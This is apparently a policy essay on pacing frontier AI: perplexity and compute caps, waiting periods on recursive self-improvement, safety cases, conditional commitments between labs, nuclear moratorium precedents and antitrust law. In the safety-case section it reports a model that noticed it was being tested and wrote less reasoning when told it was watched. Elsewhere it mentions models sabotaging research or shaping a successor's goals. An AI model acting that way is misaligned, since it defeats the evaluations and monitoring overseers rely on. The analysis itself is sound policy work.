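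Equal steps in perplexity may not be equal steps in danger. Text is partly unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence. Perplexity also compares models with one another, and there is no way to convert a value such as 0.70 into how much smarter than a person a model is. OpenAI's measure therefore doesn't yet fit the company's own principle.

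Other tests are supposed to make up for these gaps, but their results can depend heavily on the method. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A rule against models with a horizon above 40 hours would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol on the lowest figure and banned it on the other two.

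The ARC Prize Foundation got a similar result with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. On a single day in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% when it ran with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Both scores are valid, so a legal limit of 80% would have to specify which software to use in the test.

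A capability limit would make developers want low test scores instead of the high ones they have wanted so far, and making a model do worse on a test is much easier than making it do better. Measurements can still be useful, although Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Lifland and colleagues would use an index of many benchmarks, some of them private, to tell whether other limits are working and to adjust them. A wrong reading would then make a limit somewhat too loose or too strict, which is less harmful than wrongly accusing a company of a breach.

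### Compute

A compute cap restricts an input to AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that it may spend on capabilities research. The rest would go to serving customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse. In the paper's illustration of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. The paper's main estimate is for a 15% cap starting in January 2027.

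Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with either. Any work that makes models more capable counts, even if it also makes them safer. This stops companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety research, but it also restricts safety work that happens to improve models. Larsen and Dean concede that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Companies would log their compute in chip-hours and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check, an arrangement called verified compute allocation disclosure.

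Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of accelerating recursive self-improvement, by a year. The delay would be shorter if the cap started later, leaving less time before AI does most of the research, or if companies broke the cap by using hidden compute. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place.

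A delay of only a year may seem small for a cut from 64% to 15%, which leaves less than a quarter of the original compute for capabilities research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If each step takes three times as much, a developer with a quarter of the compute is only about 1.3 steps behind. ChinaTalk uses this to reassure Americans who fear losing their lead over China, but the same arithmetic limits how long a cap can delay progress.

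A cap set as a share of compute also allows more compute in absolute terms as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute doubles every year, 15% of it in two years will equal 60% of what it has today, which is almost as much as the company in the illustration spends on capabilities research without a cap. The company will still be well behind where it would have been without the cap. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests, as one option, a limit of 10% of the compute that companies were spending at the end of 2026, which stays the same however many chips they buy.

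Companies could also get around the definitions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the website version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worry most about companies using compute outside the accounts and classifying capabilities research as something else. Serving customers can also contribute to research, because a company can train new models on what its current model writes for them. In the illustration, 2% of compute goes to customer work whose output the company later trains on. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he too considers them fairly easy to game.

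Lifland and colleagues propose a way to discourage companies from misclassifying capabilities research as safety research. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for anything else. They would also publish all the code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide whether each project was about safety, since a company that hid capabilities research there would be giving it to its competitors. This removes much of the commercial reason to cheat, but if the published work improves capabilities, other companies can use it to improve their models, including companies outside the agreement.

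The MIRI draft treaty caps the compute in a single training run instead. The table shows how much its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would weaken over two years at three possible rates of algorithmic improvement.

| Compute needed for the same result halves every | After two years, 10²⁴ FLOP does what now takes | To stay as strict, the limit must fall to |
|---|---|---|
| **12 months** | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
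| **8 months** | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP |
| **4 months** | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP |

DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute as the draft allows. An equally good model could be trained within the limit after 19 months at the slowest of these rates and after about six months at the fastest.

Past rates of progress may be a poor guide, because AI now contributes to the research. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Much stricter plans face the same uncertainty. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of a research group, describes a worldwide halt to the production of chips that can train frontier models. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

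A regulator could lower a training limit every few months, but each reduction would need the parties' agreement or a formula they had accepted in advance. Larsen and Dean's cap addresses part of the problem by covering the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which a limit on individual training runs does not cover.

### Waiting time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants American legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The law has to draw a line somewhere between using models for small jobs, such as writing code that filters data, and having a model build its successor without any human involvement. AI companies have done the first for years. The second might one day be possible, and Amodei considers it dangerous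 for any company to attempt.

He proposes a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after a company builds a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the period much longer. This differs from delaying a model's release, which ChinaTalk doesn't count as pacing because a company can keep its newest model from the public for six months and use it for research the whole time.

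A simple calculation shows when a waiting period matters. Suppose a company needs *T* months to build its next model if it can use its newest one from the start, and that research with the newest model goes *s* times as fast as with the one before. If the company has to use the older model for the first *W* months, it does only *W*/*s* months' worth of work in that time. The next model then takes

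**T + W(1 − 1/s)** months.

With *T* = 4 and *W* = 3, the company needs 4 months if the new model is no better at research than the old one, 5.5 months if it is twice as fast, and 6.7 months if it is ten times as fast. A waiting period therefore adds little delay while AI is a minor help, and adds the most when self-improvement is fastest. If each model could build the next in days, a 90-day wait would limit the company to roughly four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26.

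Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, reports that the 14-day rule exempts safety work. It also quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

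The AI Futures Project has modelled all three measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If companies kept a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the delays would be about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively. The six-week delay to one pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low.

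These are medians of wide distributions from a single group's model, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Still, the delays are roughly proportional to the wait, about equal to it for full automation of research and about twice as long for white-collar automation. If this held for longer waits, which is far from certain, delaying automated research by a year would take a wait of about a year. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, and Westover mentions six months.

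According to Lifland and colleagues, another benefit of a long wait is that it postpones the point when a model can sabotage AI research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. During the wait, people can study the new model while an older, better understood one does the research.

Amodei's version applies only to models with *significantly* greater capabilities, which brings back the measurement problem. A company could improve its model in many small steps, none of them significant, and never have to wait. Auditors would also have to judge what counts as AI research, and an exemption for safety work would give companies a reason to describe more of their research as safety. Once the new model is on sale, a foreign developer that the rule doesn't bind could use it for research right away, while the company that built it waited.

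Much would depend on the agency that decides when to extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials in charge of it. A fixed waiting time gives officials less room for favouritism than one they can extend, but they couldn't lengthen it if a new model turned out to be dangerous.

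AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that in September Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible international agreement. He thought testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. Lifland objects that Amodei's November essay barely mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

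### Proof of safety as the condition for going on

All these limits hold back safe and dangerous progress alike. A developer with a harmless model would have to wait as long as one whose model was trying to escape. OpenAI's proposal that developers demonstrate safeguards at each threshold is meant to distinguish the two. It resembles what Westover calls safety-case-based pacing. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors don't find it convincing, the company must halt development until it answers their concerns.

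Lifland and colleagues make a good case for this approach in principle. Their best guess at an ideal system is a maximum level of risk enforced by independent assessors, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, because these would lower their measured risk. Development could go ahead whenever the evidence for safety was strong, and researchers could use the more capable models for safety work. The 1% figure is only an example, but a company at that limit would run an 11% risk of catastrophe over a year.

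Westover, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, argues against adopting safety cases now. This partly fits the sequence proposed by Lifland and colleagues, who had already put safety cases last because they need the most preparation. One of Westover's objections is that releasing a model is only one source of danger. If a company's security is poor, someone can steal its algorithms even if it never releases the model it built with them. A company that waits for a dangerous model before slowing down may also find it harder to stop than it expected. And other companies and governments can see a company slow down today, but they find it hard to believe a promise to stop later.

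His most important objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement and companies would press them to approve, so development would continue much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He can't see how to specify a report that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't game.

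Recent experience supports Westover. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a podcast's summary of the testing and may leave out qualifications, but a safety case would have to rely on this sort of evidence. Pachocki expects such evidence to get worse as perplexity falls.

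OpenAI's suggestion that the first threshold should depend on monitorability (how well people can monitor what a model is doing) seems sensible. If researchers can't trust either the tests or the model's written reasoning, they have little else to put in a safety case. But the first threshold could then become a halt of unknown length, and OpenAI hasn't said what would count as success.

The two sides agree on more than the title of Westover's post suggests. He wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment, and any cap or waiting period eventually needs some test of whether it is safe to lift. They disagree about what to do before that science exists. In principle, a safety-case requirement stops a company whenever the evidence is inconclusive, but Westover expects that in practice auditors would let the company continue. If he is right, a crude limit that requires no verdict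 on safety is better for now. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. He expects contested judgement calls, but thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

### Combining the limits

Leicht sorts pacing measures into input limits such as compute caps, safety gates such as safety cases, and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. He wants to combine them in sequence. He thinks practical constraints make most of them almost unworkable today, but that frightened politicians will slow AI down at some point anyway. If nobody has prepared a better method by then, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or banning new models. He therefore thinks even people who want fast progress have a reason to support pacing.

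Lifland and colleagues propose starting with the limits that are easiest to enforce. If dangerous capabilities are close, a temporary pause comes first. Next comes either a requirement for minimum shares of compute for customers and safety or a rule on the age of models used in research, followed by risk thresholds.

The limits also cover some of each other's gaps. Better algorithms weaken a compute cap by getting more capability from the same compute, but perplexity can reveal the gain if they improve pretraining. A perplexity limit misses gains from reasoning training, but the compute used for that training counts towards the cap. A waiting period covers both kinds of gain if the new model helps with research. All of this assumes that someone outside the company can check the logs, scores and dates.

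| | Capability | Compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | OpenAI: evolving limits and thresholds | Larsen and Dean: 15% cap on capabilities research | Amodei: 60 to 90 days; Anthropic's own rule: 14 days |
| **What someone measures** | Perplexity, alongside other tests | Share of chip-hours, by purpose | Days since the company built the model, and its use in research |
| **When it applies** | At each threshold, until safeguards are proven | Continuously, from January 2027 in the estimate | After each significantly more capable model |
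| **Claimed delay** | None stated | About a year to the intelligence explosion | To automated AI research: about 2 months for 60 to 90 days, about 2 weeks for 14 |
| **How it fails** | Scores aren't comparable, and perplexity misses gains after pretraining | Hidden or mislabelled compute, more chips, better algorithms | Many small upgrades, research labelled as safety work, use by outsiders |

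## Commitments that depend on what others do

A developer that adopts a compute cap or a waiting period on its own bears the whole burden, while its rivals share the safety benefit. It can limit that risk by making its promise conditional on what others do. Four designs are common, and they differ mostly in what a party must do before it knows how the others will behave.

### Four designs

A capability trigger ties a duty to what a model can do. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards that ability would require. It then tests each new model and holds back any that has the ability before the safeguards are ready. The duty doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it is a unilateral promise that takes effect later. The delay makes the promise easy to give, but it also gives the developer time to rewrite the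 promise before it has to hold anything back.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes such a rewrite. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic told Obsolete that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 text outdated, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy no longer contained the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also originally promised.

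A matching promise has the form "we will if you will". One party names a step, another confirms that it will take the same step, and both begin. If both publish the promise and neither confirms first, both can do nothing indefinitely without breaking it. A common start date solves this, and so does a third party that collects the promises and announces when they match.

A joining threshold extends the idea to many parties. Each signs separately, and nobody has to do anything until an agreed number have signed. The duty then begins for all the signatories at once.

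A release clause binds a party from the first day but releases it if its rivals fail to comply. The drafters have to settle what counts as failure, who decides that it has happened, and how much of the duty then ends. A party that knows nothing about its rivals' conduct remains bound by a release clause, whereas a matching promise would not yet bind it.

### Five developers and a threshold of four

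Suppose that five developers are racing and that the result for each is 0 (the figures are invented). Whenever one of them holds back, all five gain something because the race becomes less dangerous, but the one that holds back also loses something.

| Developer | Gain from each developer that holds back | Cost of holding back | Result if it holds back alone | Result if A, B, C and D hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
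| **A** | 3 | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| **B** | 3 | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| **C** | 2 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| **D** | 2 | 7 | −5 | 1 |
| **E** | 1 | 6 | −5 | 4 |

If commitments don't depend on what others do, none of the five parties holds back. Whatever the others do, D loses 7 and gains 2 from its own restraint, and each of the other four would also lose more than it gains.

Now suppose the developers can sign an agreement that takes effect once four have signed. E stays out because it would lose 2 as the fourth member and would do better outside the agreement than as the fifth. The others can work this out, so each of them knows that the agreement fails without its signature. Signing is then safe for A, B, C and D, because nobody has to hold back if too few sign and the result is 0, while a developer that signs after the other three gains between 1 and 7. E gets 4 without signing, which is more than C or D gets,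 and they may well resent it.

Although signing is safe, all four developers may wait, because a developer that expects the others not to sign has nothing to gain from signing. Even a small cost of signing makes waiting more likely. If lawyers and nervous investors cost each signatory 0.5 whether or not the agreement takes effect, D should sign only if it sees more than a 50% chance that A, B and C will all sign, whereas A needs only about a 7% chance that the other three will. It therefore makes sense for A to sign first and in public, followed by B and C. Once D can see three signatures, it gains by adding the fourth.

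Tabarrok (1998), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, suggested another remedy, which is to pay the signatories if the threshold is not met. With a payment of 1, each of the four does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. If they all sign for this reason, the threshold is met and nobody has to make the payment.

Developers have a different reason to wait when more of them are willing to sign than the threshold requires. Suppose public pressure cuts E's cost from 6 to 3, so that E too would gain as one of four members. Each of the five now hopes that the other four will sign. D, for example, would get 8 as the outsider but only 1 as a member. Raising the threshold to five means that no developer can benefit from the agreement without signing it. If all five sign, D gets 3 and E gets 2. But the higher threshold also gives every developer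 a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger, since it needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force thirty years later.

Members may also cheat once the agreement is in force. Suppose a breach takes one period to detect, and a release clause then frees every member. D gets 1 per period if it complies, but 6 while it cheats and 0 afterwards. Under the condition for restraint in cartels, D complies only if its discount factor is at least 0.83, while A needs only 0.22. The member that gains least from the agreement is therefore the most likely to break it. If a false alarm about D triggered the release clause, A would lose 7 in every period until the agreement resumed.

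### What people do in the laboratory

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put in a common pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group gained. The 44 students stated how much they would give for each average contribution by the others. Half of them gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others did. Many people, then, will show restraint if others do but not alone, and a minority won't show it in either case.

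In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) found that subjects cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment for everybody than when each negotiated their own. The subjects had different costs and benefits, and nobody had to take part or commit to anything. A game with four students shows why a common commitment might help. Each token a student gives returns 0.4 tokens to every student, so a student who gives one more token alone gets back only 0.4. If everyone must give whatever the lowest bidder proposes, a lowest bidder who raises the offer by one token gets back 1.6, because the other three also give one more.

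Setting one number for all parties also gives them less to bargain over, which is why Weitzman proposed negotiating a single carbon price. But a single number suits some parties badly. A uniform six-month delay would hurt a developer with one product far more than it would hurt Google.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) tests a rule that lets each party set its own threshold for joining. Each participant states the smallest number of contributors, themselves included, at which they will contribute. The mechanism then picks the largest group whose conditions all hold. If four of the five developers above answered "four" and E answered "never", those four would be bound. Participants contributed more often under this rule than when they just chose whether to give. A neutral body could apply the same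 rule to sealed promises from AI companies, so that no company would have to commit first.

Conditional commitments don't help much if the parties doubt the danger. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave six students €40 each and asked the group to raise €120 over ten rounds. If the group fell short, each member lost their remaining money with a probability the students knew. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a group that reached the target kept the other €20. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed kept an average of €4 when the risk was 90% and €36 when it was 10%. The students' reluctance to pay at low risk was therefore reasonable, but at 90% half the groups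 failed even though success was in their interest.

*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that cooperation collapsed when groups knew only a range containing the catastrophe threshold. This suggests that cooperation on AI will be difficult, since nobody knows even the range.

The comparisons between rules probably apply to AI companies better than the success rates do. If a condition removes the fear of being the only one to give, it should do so for a chief executive as well as for a student. But in these games the experimenter enforces the rules and every token is visible, whereas AI companies would have to set up enforcement and monitoring themselves. Cheating also gains a student only a few euros, but it could gain a company a model that helps build the next one. And companies answer to shareholders and governments, who may stop them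 from keeping a promise their leaders would like to keep.

### Two nuclear precedents

On 31 March 1958, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It reserved the right to resume if they continued. They did continue, since the Americans were about to start a large series. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year if the Soviet Union did too, starting on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September, and all three countries hurried to finish their tests before the deadline.

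The Soviet Union missed the deadline, testing on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise but that it would hold off for now. If he had resumed testing at once, the moratorium would have ended in its first week. Instead, nobody tested for almost three years except France, which was not part of the arrangement and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Eisenhower let the formal promise expire at the end of 1959 and said only that he would announce any resumption beforehand. The Soviet government had said it would not resume unless the Western powers did.

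On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. It blamed Western conduct, including the French tests. By the end of October it had set off dozens of devices, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the work must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but needed until April 1962 to begin a new series of atmospheric tests.

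The moratorium restrained explosions but not preparations for them. An AI company could exploit the same gap by designing experiments and collecting chips during a pause, then starting a huge training run the day it ended. A notice period would help only if it included some check on preparations.

On 27 September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears about who controlled Soviet weapons, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,150 warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind but did not make the US reductions conditional on its response. Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October by promising to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range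 missile warheads, remove tactical weapons from ships, and cut strategic warheads to 5,000, 1,000 below the limit in a treaty signed that July.

In eight days, the two sides agreed on more than negotiators had managed in years of talks about such weapons. But neither side could verify what the other did. American officials later accused Russia of not keeping some of its promises, and they had no right to inspect.

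How much each government had to give up explains the difference between 1991 and 1961 better than whether the first step was conditional. In 1991 the Warsaw Pact had just dissolved and many of these weapons had lost their purpose, so Bush gave up little even if Gorbachev did nothing. In 1961 the Soviet military wanted to test new designs. Frontier AI is more like 1961 in this respect, because developers badly want what they would be giving up.

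### The exchange of 2026

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) describes the problem much as the table of five developers does. Its 1,386 signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They included Amodei, Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever added that an effort to pace AI development works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone.

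The letter does not commit its signatories to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game because each party's choice depends on what it thinks the others believe. He also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved.

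At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, Anthropic would give a permanent place in the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and at once, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies.

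Altman answered the same day. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he called the evaluators a great idea and added "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

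In this exchange, which has since led to a lawsuit, one company went first and another copied it, as in 1991. It isn't quite a matching promise, because Anthropic did not make its step depend on OpenAI's, and Altman didn't say that OpenAI would stop if Anthropic did. As in 1991, the step also required little sacrifice, because evaluators don't slow anyone down. Even so, Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

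Amodei and Altman differed on what companies may do next. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that American companies could coordinate. Two days later Altman wrote that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports his example that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a company can write safety cases alone, while the shared limit on the rate of progress that Amodei had in mind requires at least two companies.

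Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI has since used the experience to argue for shared standards, writing that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

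Anthropic also decided on its own to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. No incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company is moving more than 100 further employees to security, safeguards and alignment. It will extend the delay past January if it is "not satisfied" with its progress, so any extension depends on Anthropic's assessment of its own work.

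Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though one day's trading may have had other causes.

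Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the same post, defended Anthropic's refusal to go further alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make the world less safe. The reasoning is valid, but every company can apply it to itself. If each of the five developers in the example trusts itself more than the other four, none will stop, even though four of them are wrong about being the safest.

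### The release clauses

Both companies had already put this reasoning into their safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

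Rodriguez rightly treats this clause as evidence of competitive pressure, but it is fairly strict for a release clause. It requires a specific act by a rival and leaves some of the duty in place. However, the remaining duty could be weak. If a careless company has safeguards worth 10 on some scale, OpenAI could in principle go from 80 to 11, as long as it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed. If every company had the same clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

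Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore dropped its earlier promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

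This condition is looser than OpenAI's because no rival has to do anything wrong. Anthropic has no duty to pause if a competitor is close behind, even one with excellent safeguards. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if a few months is not a significant lead, the duty would seldom apply. The grounds for exemption have also broadened. In 2023 the policy allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as one involving a rogue state. By late 2024 it required only that another developer be about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

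| Commitment or act | Did it start because of a promise about rivals? | What can end it or change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's evaluators** (12 September) | No: unilateral | No condition announced |
| **OpenAI's evaluators** (12 September) | No: it copied Anthropic's step | No condition announced |
| **OpenAI's training pause** (September) | No: unilateral | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards |
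| **Anthropic's pretraining delay** (30 November) | No: unilateral | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |
| **OpenAI's 2025 framework** | No: capability trigger | A rival's release without comparable safeguards |
| **Anthropic's policy 3.0** | Partly: the duty to pause requires a significant lead | The loss of that lead |

All the restraint in 2026 was thus unilateral. Where a company's commitment depends on its rivals, their actions can only give it a reason to do less. No company has promised to do more if others join it. Anthropic could say that it will extend its six-week delay to six months once OpenAI, Google and Meta commit to the same delay. As with a joining threshold, it would give up little if they refused.

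Companies have reasons to stay silent. They have no tested way of checking one another's compliance, and an explicit conditional offer is riskier under competition law than a parallel gesture. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, OpenAI is also likely to find it very hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. A company can still say what it would accept. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to state whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. A pause that also bound authoritarian states would remove one of Amodei's objections, but he hasn't said whether he would then support it.

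## Competition law and agreements among AI companies

If two AI companies promise each other to slow down, their customers may be able to sue them. Competition law developed to stop cartels, and it is especially strict about agreements among competitors to produce less. It makes little allowance for companies that limit production because they think their product is dangerous.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

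The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. If Anthropic delays a model because it is worried, and OpenAI sees this and decides to delay one too, neither has broken the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case whose plaintiffs alleged little more than similar behavior by telephone companies. But companies can reach an agreement without writing it down or even discussing it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking them to require a minimum ticket price for later showings. Each distributor could see the other seven names, and they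 largely complied. The Court held that knowing they were being invited to act together, and going along with it, was enough to establish an agreement. An essay inviting a whole industry to slow down resembles that letter in some respects.

Once a court finds an agreement, it has to choose a standard for judging it. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", which means that the plaintiff needn't show any harm and the defendant can't offer a justification. Price fixing, dividing up markets and limiting output usually fall in this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football, because sports teams can't compete without agreeing on some rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

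A joint slowdown looks like a limit on output, so courts may condemn it without applying the rule of reason. Even if they apply it, they may not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

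Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies than with the engineers who banned competitive bidding, because the harm from AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. Harm to outsiders doesn't distinguish the two cases very well, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. It may matter more that the engineers' ban covered every job, dangerous or not, whereas a pause could apply only when a model fails a safety test.

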